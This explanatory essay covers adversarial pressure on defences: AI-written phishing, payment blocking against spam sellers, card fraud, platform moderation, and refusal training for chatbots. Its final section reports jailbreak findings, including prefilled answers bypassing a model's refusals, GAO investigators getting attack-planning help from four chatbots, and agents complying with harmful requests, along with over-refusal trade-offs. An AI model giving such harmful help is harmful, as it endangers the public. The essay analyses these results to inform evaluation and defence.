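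Attackers also seem to be using AI to test which wordings get past defences and attract clicks, according to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025). Lowd and Meek analysed this search twenty years earlier, but AI now writes the variants. Scams sent to mobile phones are similarly varied. Among messages collected from Reddit, *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) found that more than 95% resembled other scams in meaning but not in sentence structure.

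AI has made it cheap to tailor messages to their recipients. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent test emails to about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training. Generic phishing emails got 3.9% of recipients to click, whether a person or an AI had written them. Emails that an AI had personalized with information from the web got 10.0% to click and cost about three cents each. Emails that people had personalized by hand got 24.2% to click. The researchers used AI models that an attacker could run on his own computers, and did not try to get the best possible results from them.

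In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), fully automated emails had the same 54% success rate as emails written by human experts. The large difference from the university experiment suggests that such rates depend heavily on the recipients and the experimental setup. In the same paper, an older AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was tested as a detector and correctly classified 97.25% of 381 emails, with no false alarms.

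That is a good result, but it comes from a static test, and the sample is too small to show that false alarms are rare enough for everyday use. Even if all 381 emails had been legitimate, seeing no false alarms would have been compatible with an actual false positive rate of nearly 0.8%. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) found that two more recent models detected phishing well, but that their results depended on whether they had metadata as well as text. They also had trouble telling spam from legitimate mail, a distinction people disagree on too.

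### Following the money

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced spam from the email to the delivered parcel. Most anti-spam work had focused on email delivery, but they wanted to know which part of the business would be hardest for spammers to replace.

Researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam sent between August and October 2010, and used automated browsers to visit enough of them to cover the domains behind 98% of the total. They grouped similar pages and picked out shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and counterfeit software. These shops accounted for 38% of the links and used about 69,000 domains, but belonged to only 45 *affiliate programs* or store brands. An affiliate program typically supplies the shop's website, takes payments and arranges delivery, while independent spammers bring in customers for a commission of 30–50%.

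Selling Viagra through one spam email involved many parties. A network of hijacked computers sent the email, which linked to a domain from a Russian registrar, with a name server in China and a web server in Brazil. The payment page was on a machine in Turkey, and the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan. The parcel arrived from India ten days later.

To identify the banks, the researchers tried to place 120 orders, using a new prepaid Visa card each time so that the card issuer could tell them where each payment went. Of these orders, 76 received authorization, 56 went through to final payment, and 49 arrived. The 76 authorized purchases involved 13 acquiring banks, which accept card payments on behalf of shops. (The paper's text gives 13, but its table lists 14.) When the researchers weighted the shops by how much spam advertised them, just three banks handled payments for more than 95% of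 the goods. This assumes that all the shops in a program use the same bank, and the purchases contained only two exceptions.

Domains were concentrated too, with almost 40% coming from one registrar, but sellers could replace a domain far more easily than a bank.

| What the seller needs | Supply at the time | Cost of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | About 900 accredited registrars | Often under $1 when bought in bulk |
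| Web hosting | Thousands of companies and millions of hijacked computers | Available on demand, sometimes for $30 a month |
| Card payments | Few banks willing to take the business | At least five days and often weeks, plus fees and withheld revenue |

The researchers kept placing orders for another four months. Many programs changed banks in that time, but only one of the banks they used was new to the researchers. The researchers suggested that American card-issuing banks refuse certain kinds of payment to a blacklist of acquiring banks. A modest number of test purchases would keep the list up to date, and defenders could add a bank much faster than sellers could find a new one, which Levchenko and colleagues called "a rare asymmetry favoring the anti-spam community".

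### What happened when the accounts came under attack

Card companies and trademark owners soon tried something close to this. In June 2011, Visa introduced stricter rules and higher fines for banks that served sellers of counterfeit goods. Trademark owners could make a test purchase and report it, and the card network would trace the acquiring bank and demand action. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) studied the results in *Priceless*. Over two years, they attempted 676 orders from 40 affiliate programs, and 429 succeeded. They also obtained data on about 170 complaints. An account that drew a complaint usually disappeared within 30 days.

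They then checked what happened to their next order from the same program after an account fell out of use.

| Next order | After a complaint (48 accounts) | No complaint (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 10% | 36% |
| Went through a different bank | 69% | 45% |
| Did not succeed | 21% | 18% |

Across both trades, complaints were strongly associated with a change of bank, but only weakly with an inability to take payments at all. Among software sellers, orders stopped succeeding after 6 of 16 accounts with complaints (38%) and after 18% of those without. Among pharmacies, the figures were 4 of 32 (13%) and 18%, so complaints did not seem to make failure more likely. These numbers are small, and some of the accounts without complaints may have closed under other kinds of pressure.

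Even a successful move was expensive. Banks that serve risky merchants commonly hold back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover disputed payments, and a seller who loses an account may lose that money too. McCoy and colleagues say the amount could often exceed $1 million.

The campaign against counterfeit software was far more effective because one large manufacturer targeted every seller and kept complaining about each new account they opened. A bank that took on such a client could expect trouble almost immediately. In late November 2011, one program told its affiliates that it was closing while it looked for a new bank. Someone on a Russian-language forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" (OEM was the trade's term for this software) and reported a week later that all the programs had closed. More of the pharmacies survived because complaints against them were less comprehensive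 and their business was larger and more profitable.

The survivors adapted in several ways:

- **Screening customers.** Some pharmacies phoned new buyers or asked for identity documents, and one wanted to see a prescription. Others blocked internet addresses and card issuers that they associated with test purchases.
- **Dropping brands.** Two software programs removed the complaining manufacturer's products and went on selling counterfeits of other brands. The manufacturer then no longer had grounds to complain. Some pharmacies replaced brand-name drugs with generic versions.
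- **Disguising sales.** In 2010, close to 90% of the pharmacy payments carried the correct code for the type of business. By the last two months of the study, close to 70% carried a false one, such as the code for a grocery shop. One software seller put payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency.
- **Taking other forms of payment.** Sellers tried bank transfers, Western Union, PayPal and Bitcoin. For software, at least, this did not work.

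The first of these responses reversed the usual roles. The sellers now had to filter their customers, while the investigators changed names, addresses and cards to get past the filter. The filter's false positives were genuine customers who gave up. After one program began asking for photo identification, an affiliate reported that only about 10% of his orders were going through.

### Card fraud and late labels

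The buyers in these cases knew they were paying. In ordinary card fraud, a thief uses someone else's card details, and the bank has to decide within seconds whether to approve the payment. It can compare the payment with the customer's past spending, which gives it more information than most spam filters have. But the bank may not find out for months whether its decision was right.

A model that detects fraud learns from *labels*, records of which past payments were fraudulent. Thieves sometimes wait weeks before using stolen card details. The cardholder then has to notice the charge, and most card networks accept disputes many months after a payment, according to McCoy and colleagues. Suppose criminals adopt a new method at the start of March and use it for 1,000 payments that month, and cardholders report 400 of them by the end of the month. If the bank retrains its model on 1 April, the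 data will label 400 of those payments as fraud and 600 as legitimate. By June the labels will be much more accurate, but the criminals may have switched to another method. An email provider gets its labels sooner, since a user can mark a message as spam as soon as it arrives.

Some labels never arrive, partly because cardholders overlook small fraudulent charges. Banks also often can't tell whether a payment they declined was genuine, because the customer may just use another card. The rates of missed fraud and wrongly declined payments are therefore both uncertain, and neither reflects fraud methods that nobody has noticed.

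Criminals adapt to the model. Rios Insua and colleagues give the example of fraudsters who learn that a very large payment is likely to attract attention and make several smaller ones instead. A bank that looked only at large payments would see fraud decline, even though it had moved to smaller payments.

### Chip cards and displacement

Chip cards displaced fraud on a national scale, from counterfeit cards to online payments. A magnetic strip gives a shop's terminal the same data every time, so anyone who copies the data can make a working counterfeit. A chip uses a secret key to calculate a new code for each payment, so a thief can't reuse an old one. But online shops don't read the chip and usually ask only for details printed on the card.

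In the United States, the main card networks changed their rules in October 2015 so that shops without chip terminals generally had to bear the cost of counterfeit fraud. Federal Reserve estimates show that fraud in face-to-face card payments fell from about $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while fraud in remote payments, such as online purchases, rose from $3.4 billion to about $4.6 billion. The increase was larger than the fall, but some of it would probably have happened anyway because online shopping was growing.

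A shop that looked only at its own counterfeit losses would consider the chip a great success, but a bank that covered both kinds of payment would be less impressed. A measure that displaces crime can still be worthwhile, because criminals presumably started with the method that suited them best, and the next one may cost them more or pay less. The benefit is the difference between the two methods, which is usually much smaller than the fall in the original crime.

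A fraudster who can't get past a bank's identity checks can instead persuade the customer to make the payment, for example by posing as the bank, a romantic partner or an investment adviser. The trade body UK Finance put British losses from such *authorised push payment* fraud at about £450 million in 2024. *Send to which account?* (2025) cites a Federal Trade Commission announcement that US consumers reported $12.5 billion in losses from all kinds of fraud that year.

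Passwords, security codes and fingerprint checks do little against these scams, since the real customer is making the payment. A bank can ask what the payment is for, but the fraudster may have told the victim how to answer. But the fraudster still needs an account to receive the money, and banks can close accounts. *Send to which account?* tested an AI system that poses as a victim and keeps fraudsters talking. The conversations averaged 12 turns over 11 days. Like the test purchases from spam-advertised shops, such conversations could help banks find the accounts behind the messages.

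### When a scarce resource is the better target

Better filters and payment blocks reduce a spammer's income in different ways. Suppose a spammer sends 100 million emails and 1% get past the filters. If one in every 100,000 delivered emails leads to a $100 order, and the commission is 40%, the spammer earns $400. A filter that lets through a tenth as many emails cuts this to $40, but the spammer can make up the loss by sending ten times as many or finding better wording. If the shop can't take payments, the spammer earns nothing, however many emails arrive.

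Blocking a resource works best when attackers need it and can't quickly replace it. Closing domains was easy, but attackers could quickly replace them. Defenders also need a cheap way to find the resource and someone with the power to cut it off. A test purchase cost a few tens of dollars, and Visa could put pressure on banks even in countries where selling the goods might have been legal. The contrast between software and pharmacies suggests that persistence matters too, because a seller who loses one account will look for another.

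This approach can also harm honest users. Visa classed all online pharmacies as high-risk, including legitimate ones, which made it harder for them to open accounts. Once sellers started disguising their payments with false codes, banks had to decide whether a supposed grocery shop was really a pharmacy. As in spam filtering, they had to classify cases where an opponent could change the evidence. Unlike rewording a spam email, though, using a false code exposed the seller and the bank to penalties.

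Blocking payments doesn't stop emails that steal passwords or install malware without selling anything. Other resources that attackers need may be only slightly scarce. Google (2015) studied how criminals registered accounts in bulk and used what it learned to raise the black-market price of its accounts by 30–40%. That increase could ruin a spammer who needs thousands of accounts and earns very little from each, but it would hardly matter to someone who needs only one, such as a person seeking a single dangerous answer from a chatbot. Blocking payments wouldn't stop that person either, because they aren't selling anything.

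## Content moderation on platforms

Spammers and fraudsters also use social media, but much of what platforms remove comes from people who are merely angry. In early 2021, Twitter ran a six-week trial that detected offensive replies just before people posted them. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports that 63% of the 219,052 users in the trial wrote only one such reply, while 8% wrote five or more. By contrast, Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes an operation in Pakistan that mass-produced about 575,000 accounts and left most of them idle, probably to let them age before use. A single platform has to deal with both kinds of user, often with the same tools.

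### Matching copies of known material

Once moderators have removed a picture, a platform can block further copies automatically. An ordinary hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, is little use for this because changing one pixel changes the whole code. Platforms therefore use a *perceptual hash*, which depends on what the picture looks like. A simple version has three steps:

1. Shrink the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 squares and discard the colour.
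2. Calculate the average brightness of the 64 squares.
3. Write 1 for each square that is brighter than average and 0 for each of the others.

The result is a code of 64 bits. Saving the picture at a lower quality leaves most squares on the same side of the average, so perhaps two or three bits change. The platform compares the code with those in its database and treats the picture as a copy if, say, five or fewer bits differ. It can match a video by hashing a series of frames.

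Someone who films a screen with a phone shifts and tilts the picture, so the squares no longer line up and many more bits change. The platform could allow for this by accepting larger differences, but then unrelated pictures would start to match. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021) studied this trade-off for proposals to scan pictures on people's own devices. Its attack altered more than 99.9% of images enough to escape matching without changing what they showed. A threshold loose enough to make the attack harder would probably flag over a billion images a day by mistake. By contrast, *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) found three widely used algorithms notably robust against attackers who can't see how the algorithm works, so it's unclear how much skill a deliberate attack requires.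 Copies can also escape without any skill, as Facebook found in March 2019.

### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast part of the attack on Facebook Live. *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019) reports that the broadcast had fewer than 200 views, and that the video had about 4,000 in total before Facebook removed it. No one reported the broadcast until 12 minutes after it ended. Before Facebook knew about the video, someone on the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on another site.

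Facebook hashed the original video of the Christchurch attack so that its systems would remove similar-looking uploads. *Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) reported that Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours. It blocked more than 1.2 million of these at upload and removed about 300,000 after people had posted them. Facebook also found more than 800 visually distinct versions.

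Facebook therefore stopped about 80% of the copies it found before anyone could see them there. The figures leave out any copies it never found, so they don't show what share of all copies it stopped. Each version had nearly 1,900 copies on average, so one new hash could block many uploads from people who were just passing on what they had received.

Rosen describes two groups whose copies were hard to match. A core of "bad actors" worked together to keep uploading versions they had edited to defeat detection. A broader set of people, some of whom wanted to condemn the attack, made matching harder by accident, for example by filming a television or recording a computer screen. Websites also re-cut the video to attract visitors. Rosen doesn't say how many of the 800 versions came from each group, so the figure can't be read as a count of deliberate attempts to evade detection.

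Facebook added audio matching, which could catch a copy that looked different but had the same soundtrack. This works well against accidental changes, since someone filming a television usually records the sound too. It is less dependable against editors who learn about it and can also change the sound.

Matching could not have stopped the original broadcast, because there was nothing to match it to. Facebook also had classifiers for violent video, but according to Rosen they missed this one because they had been trained on too few similar examples. More sensitive classifiers could have flagged thousands of harmless video game streams, and reviewers might have overlooked a real attack among them.

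### Classifiers for new material

Most hate speech and bullying is new text, so platforms use classifiers to score it, as spam filters score emails. In 2022, Facebook hid a comment from the default view if its classifier for violence and incitement scored the comment above a set threshold. If the score passed a higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment and warned the author.

*Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (Davis and Bhattacharyya, 2021) points out that bullying is especially hard to classify because so much depends on context. The same insult can be a joke between friends or part of a campaign against a classmate. This difficulty exists even if the person posting has never thought about the classifier.

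Persistent users make the problem worse. Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, replaces blocked words in its chat with hash signs, so users see at once what the filter has caught. Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, collected about two million messages from four games and read those of 94 users whom the filter had repeatedly blocked. These users misspelled words, spread them over several messages or tried one variant after another. Some only wanted to swear, but in one exchange a user asked a child in sixth grade for a phone number and, when the filter blocked the request, repeated it in pieces. The filter checked each message separately, and none of the pieces meant much on its own.

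Kaushik and Hasan recommend judging whole conversations. Because doing this for everyone would be expensive, they suggest reserving slower, more capable models for users with many blocked messages. Their sample can't show how common such persistence is because, from a pool of more than 105,000 people, they chose only users with at least seven blocked messages.

Coordinated networks can avoid text classifiers altogether. Meta notes that dormant accounts produce no content to classify, and that fake charity pages asked for donations without posting a suspicious link. It found such operations through coordination between accounts, unusual patterns in account setup, and information from partners. The people behind Doppelganger, a long-running Russian influence campaign, responded to years of blocking by starting several smaller campaigns with different tactics while the original continued.

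### Coded language

People often use coded words, known as *algospeak*, to get past filters while still being understood by readers. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, argue that these two aims conflict, because a heavier disguise also hides the meaning from readers. They disguised 20 false claims about COVID-19 in seven ways and to five degrees, then asked seven language models to detect the false claims and, separately, to recover the original words.

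GPT-4o-mini, the model reported in most detail, missed half of the claims once they contained about 2.7 code words on average. But a single code word cut its success at recovering the original claim to about 40%. Misspelled words were much easier to recover, but the model still flagged over 80% of the claims at the heaviest level of misspelling. Someone who wants a large audience therefore gives up readers to get past the filter, much as Dalvi and colleagues' spammer dilutes a sales pitch. However, the experiment used models in place of human readers, and people who already share a code can understand far more, so a drug seller with regular customers may lose very few of them.

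Coded spellings spread widely after Instagram banned hashtags promoting eating disorders in 2012. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, studied 2.4 million posts that used one of 17 restricted hashtags or any of 672 variants. They measured each variant's distance from the original as the fewest letters one would have to add, remove or replace. The second tag in the title is one change away from the first, and the third is two changes away.

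Variants became more common after the ban, especially those three or four changes from the original. Just over half of the posts in the collection had a variant and none of the original tags. Variants did not grow as rapidly on Twitter over the same period, which suggests that the ban was responsible. Unusual spelling may also have become a way to belong as well as to evade the ban, which would help explain why the variants lasted. Newcomers used them most, and posts with the more distant spellings got more likes.

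A platform can't assume that coded spelling signals bad intent. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026) gives the example of TikTok users who write "leg booty" for LGBT. Disguised eating-disorder hashtags also have mixed uses. In a TikTok sample in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2024), 55 of the 61 uses of one misspelled tag appeared with the hashtag for recovery. *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (2024) also found recovery and awareness content under many of the disguised tags. Blocking every variant would silence some people who are trying to get better.

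### What people do after a removal or a warning

Most people don't respond to enforcement by inventing coded language. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, examined 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. To separate the effect of a deletion from the traits of people whose comments get deleted, they compared comments that scored just above the deletion threshold with those just below it. The two groups are nearly identical except that Facebook deleted far more of the first.

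Among people without a recent violation, deleting a comment reduced the number of their comments that Facebook hid or deleted over the next week by 0.12, about half the average of 0.23 for people just below the threshold. The effect lasted at least four weeks. These people also posted less at first, but that effect faded. Deletion also reduced violations among people with a previous violation, whom Facebook also suspended for a day. Hiding a comment had no clear effect on either group.

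The study counts only violations that Facebook acted on, so someone who learned to disguise threats would look reformed. But disguise can't easily explain why, in threads with 20 or fewer comments, deleting one comment also reduced later violations by other people. Facebook doesn't show them the deletion, so they could hardly have learned from it how to avoid the classifier. More likely, they no longer had a threat to reply to.

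Removal has less effect on how people express themselves. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (Srinivasan, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues, 2019) studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum where moderators remove comments by hand, often hours after they appear. The delay made it possible to compare rule-breakers whose comments had already been removed with rule-breakers whose comments were still up. Removal reduced rule-breaking soon afterwards, but there was no evidence that it made people's language less toxic.

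Twitter's trial tested a gentler measure. Half of the users saw a prompt asking them to reconsider before they posted an offensive reply. When prompted, they posted the reply unchanged 69% of the time, edited it 22% of the time and cancelled it 9% of the time. Overall, they sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the users who got no prompts, and about as many replies in total.

Katsaros and colleagues also compared 100 edited replies with the originals. They judged 37 less offensive and three more offensive, and 23 had no real change. In another 18, the user had only disguised a swear word with asterisks or other characters, although they could have posted the original unchanged. At that rate, about 4% of prompts led users to disguise a swear word and 8% led to a milder reply. The prompt works because most of these users aren't planning to defeat it, and an organized network would ignore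 it and post the reply anyway.

### Prevalence

Platforms need a measure of how much harmful material their users see. Meta uses *prevalence*, the share of all views that fall on content that breaks its rules, which it estimates by having reviewers label samples. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, Second Quarter 2022* (Bickert, 2022) reported that the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook in mid-2022 was 0.08–0.09%, or eight to nine views in every 10,000.

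Prevalence has a big advantage over the *proactive rate*, the share of removed content that the company found before a user reported it. Even a proactive rate of 90% leaves out everything that nobody found or reported, while prevalence includes such material if it turns up in the sample. Prevalence also gives a post with a million views a million times the weight of a post with one view.

Weighting by views makes sense for harm without an opponent. If each view of a cruel comment does a little damage, halving the views roughly halves the damage. But the damage an opponent does may depend little on views. A message that lures one child to another app needs only one reader. If such messages made up one in ten million views, a sample of 100,000 views would almost certainly contain none. The 575,000 idle accounts in Pakistan would add almost nothing to prevalence until someone used them. A reviewer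 who doesn't know a code may also label a coded post as harmless.

Removal counts alone don't show whether moderation is improving. Meta (2026) reports that it acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. The increase could mean that its detection improved, that people created more fake accounts, or both. Meta's estimate of the share of fake accounts among daily users rose from 4% to 5%.

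Prevalence can also change when users' behaviour doesn't. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the figure for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in one quarter. Meta attributed this to changes in how it trained its reviewers and organized their work.

### Meta's decision to remove less

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that its automated systems would concentrate on severe violations, such as those involving terrorism and drugs, and that it would rely more on users' reports for less severe ones. It also dropped some of its rules on speech, including some about immigrants and transgender people, and ended its fact-checking programme, as described in Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*. Meta said it wanted to allow more speech and make fewer mistakes.

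There was a reasonable case for the change. When harmful posts are rare, even an accurate classifier can remove a lot of legitimate ones. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, the industry group NetChoice praised the emphasis on false positives. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, was encouraged that Meta had admitted to mistakes in its automated moderation. EFF (2025) pointed to reports that some of these mistakes had led to heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content, and hoped that Meta would relax its rules for all users, not only on disputed topics in American politics.

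Critics expected more abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) warned that enforcement could stop in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and bullying. Relying on reports also works only if someone sees the harm and is willing to report it, and nobody who watched the Christchurch broadcast live reported it.

By mid-2025, Meta had cut its enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Removing fewer posts could produce such a drop even if Meta's systems were no more accurate. If 10% of a company's removals are mistakes, it makes 100 mistakes when it removes 1,000 posts and 25 when it removes 250, a fall of 75%. Social Media Today argued that Meta was making fewer mistakes because it was enforcing less, and that this meant more harm.

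A better test is *precision*, the share of enforcement actions that were correct. In the first half of 2026 it averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta first published the figure with its results for the third quarter of 2025, so outsiders can't tell whether precision improved after the January change. Precision also doesn't count harmful posts that stay up.

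For those, prevalence is still the best public figure. Meta described it as largely unchanged for most types of violation in early 2025, but Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* and Meta's later reports show that violent and graphic content on Facebook was an exception.

| Quarter | Violent and graphic content, share of Facebook views | Meta's main explanation for the change |
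|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Changes in how reviewers label samples |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automated detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

Prevalence roughly tripled, but the table can't show how much of that came from the decision to enforce less. The change in labelling alone may account for much of it. On Facebook, bullying and harassment also rose in early 2025, while nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits the fall to large language models that caught material its older systems had missed, so a company can sometimes reduce harmful content without accepting more mistakes.

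By concentrating on severe violations, Meta also concentrates on many of the people most likely to adapt, such as terrorist groups and drug sellers. Less severe violations come more often from people who post in anger. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that automatically deleting a threat of violence makes the person who posted it less likely to make another. If the same is true of bullying, Meta has cut back on automated enforcement where each deletion may do the most lasting good. However, a classifier is also especially likely to misclassify a joke as abuse when it screens for bullying.

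## Refusal training

Platforms mostly judge what people have already written, but a chatbot's developer can also train the model not to write certain things. That protection stays with the model wherever it runs. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) gives the example of an analyst at a defence agency who uses a model on a closed network. The analyst asks for a summary of public reports on a chemical plant accident, then asks how to cause one and calls it a training exercise. Nobody filters the conversation from outside, so the model itself has to answer the first request and decline the second.

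### How a model learns to decline

A language model starts by learning to predict text, and at that stage it may continue a request for bomb-making instructions as readily as a request for a recipe. Developers then teach it when to decline, usually with some combination of three methods:

1. People or other models write suitable answers to a set of example requests, and training makes the model more likely to produce those answers.
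2. The developer supplies two answers to the same request and marks one as better. For a dangerous request the better answer is a refusal, and for a harmless one that sounds similar it is a helpful reply. Training makes the better answer more likely relative to the other.
3. The model writes its own answers, a grader (often another model) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

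Scale AI applied the first two methods to Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, an open-weight model from the chip company NVIDIA. It used the third on a larger model, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, which complied with most requests to profile people, such as requests to flag job candidates who were probably foreign-born. That training took 27 hours of GPU time and cost about $186.

With the third method, the scoring determines how cautious the model becomes. Suppose the grader deducts 10 points for helping with a harmful request and 1 point for refusing a harmless one. If q is the chance that a request is harmful, answering loses 10q points on average and refusing loses 1 − q. Refusing is therefore better whenever

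q > 1/11, or about 9%

A model that learned this lesson perfectly would refuse a request with a 10% chance of being harmful, even though nine in ten people sending it would mean no harm. It would also answer any request that looked less than 9% likely to be harmful, which attackers can exploit because they write most of the evidence the model uses to make that judgement.

A model trained only on examples has to infer the rule behind them. In late 2024, OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches the rule directly. The developer shows the model a written policy with each practice request and has it reason about how the policy applies before it answers. A grader that also has the policy selects the good attempts. The developer then removes the policy from the requests and trains the model on these attempts, so it learns to recall the rules and reason from them.

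Another change is to have the grader judge what the answer contains. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, published in 2025 with GPT-5, gives the example of a user who asks how much energy it takes to ignite a firework display. The user may be planning a Fourth of July party or building a bomb, and would ask the same question either way. Refusal training forces the model to choose between full help and none, based on a guess about intent. OpenAI instead trained GPT-5 to be as helpful as it could within limits on the answer's content. This ought to be harder to game, for the same reason that a filter on answers is harder to evade than one on questions.

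Scale AI's *FORTRESS* (2025) gives some idea of how much these methods achieve. It tests models with 500 public requests that experts wrote to get past refusals on subjects such as weapons and terrorism. Each request has a harmless counterpart, and graders score each answer on four to seven questions that experts wrote for that request.

| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Before training | After training |
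|---|---|---|
| Risk score, reasoning off | 56.4 | 38.1 |
| Risk score, reasoning on | 25.8 | 15.3 |
| Over-refusal score, reasoning on | 8.0% | 12.5% |

Lower is better in every row. Reasoning before answering helped more than the extra training did, since the original model with reasoning on outperformed the retrained model with reasoning off. Scale AI sells this kind of training and also created the benchmark, so an independent test might show less favorable results.

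### Plain requests and disguised ones

Refusal training works well on plainly worded requests. HarmBench is a set of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and chemical weapons. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* data cover 81 models that received the requests directly. The lab classes this version as saturated, meaning it no longer separates good models from better ones by much. The original HarmBench used 16 kinds of attack to present the same requests.

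The training also carries over to subjects that the examples left out. After training, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt declined 59% of requests to profile people, up from 8%. It declined 54% in two areas missing from the training data, one of which was tenant screening. But the people in these tests didn't disguise their requests. An employer who wants to sort candidates by religion may also state that purpose openly.

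An opponent looks for ways to make the same harmful request in a form that the training examples don't cover. Developers can collect thousands of phrasings, but they can't cover every language, pretext, fictional setting and sequence of questions. When a request is unlike the examples, the model relies on whatever pattern it learned from them, and that pattern may depend partly on alarming words or a hostile tone. Ordinary use is unlikely to expose this weakness, because few honest users phrase requests in such unusual ways.

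A model that refuses almost all direct requests for harmful help can still comply with most of them under attack. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, tested a leading Chinese open-weight model with requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. It complied with 0.3% of direct requests. When the researchers left the requests unchanged but wrote the opening of the model's answer, using the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4%. This probably works because a refusal normally comes in the first few words of an answer, so training has most of its effect there and much less once an answer has begun. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) likewise found strong results on standard tests, but under attack the share of safe answers fell below 6% in the worst case.

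People can get past refusals without any special software. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in the spring of 2026. The investigators posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI and asked for help with a bombing or an attack on the power grid. All four chatbots refused the first prompts, which came from published research. The investigators then improvised, using what GAO called "common safeguard-bypassing techniques". In under 12 hours per chatbot, they obtained information from each that GAO judged a person could probably use to carry out an attack.

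GAO checked some of this information with a bomb squad commander and an electricity industry specialist, and checked whether the suggested materials were available. It didn't build anything and couldn't verify every step. The companies pointed out that their products had changed since the tests. Even so, all four chatbots would have received a perfect score on a static test that stopped after the prepared prompts.

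OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses from the investigation and judged that only three, less than 1%, fell short of its current policy, even though the conversation or conversations they came from produced a viable plan. Training that judges one answer at a time can miss harm spread across several answers, just as the Roblox chat filter passed a request for a child's phone number because it arrived in pieces.

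Repeating a harmful request word for word can be enough to get past some refusals. In December 2026 Arena, a company that ranks AI models, published a test of 15 open-weight models working as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report on the test, says that Arena picked 735 dangerous requests from 180,000 real conversations and gave each one to every model five times. The models complied in about 15% of runs, but on average a model complied with 28.8% of the requests at least once in five tries.

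The most permissive model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs and complied at least once with 68.3% of requests. If every run had carried the same independent chance of compliance, the second figure would have been about 95%. The model must therefore have refused or accepted some requests nearly every time. Repeating a request helps an attacker less than the 95% figure suggests, and when the model always refuses a request, the obvious next step is to reword it.

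Arena's results also suggest that the first step of an answer matters for agents. Models that began by using a tool complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that began with text. However, a model that is going to refuse has less reason to use a tool, so the first step may reflect the model's tendency to comply more than it causes compliance. In 29.5% of cases, the model refused only after it had taken an action.

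### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

A developer could get a perfect score on harmful requests by training a model to refuse everything. The Safety Index, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched on 1 December 2026, therefore combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals (Artificial Analysis, *Toward a safer future*, 2026).

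The index has five parts. Four adapt public tests, including FORTRESS, the cybersecurity test CyberSecEval and OR-Bench, which measures over-refusal. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the company's own and tests whether refusals withstand common adversarial techniques. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and privacy, which depends heavily on context. This makes the scores easier to defend, but readers can learn little from them about the borderline requests that cause much of the trouble with refusals.

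The adversarial part is an improvement on plain requests, but it uses common techniques, which developers are most likely to have trained against. GAO's investigators also used common techniques, but chose each follow-up based on the model's last answer. A model could resist a standard set of attacks and still give in to someone who adapts this way. Artificial Analysis plans to add more sophisticated attacks in later versions.

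The index also tests open and closed models differently. It tests closed models through their developers' services, with any filters the developers have added, and runs open-weight models without a safety classifier. This fairly represents what a motivated user would face, but it is a poor way to compare refusal training, because a closed model with weak training and a good filter could score higher than a model with better training.

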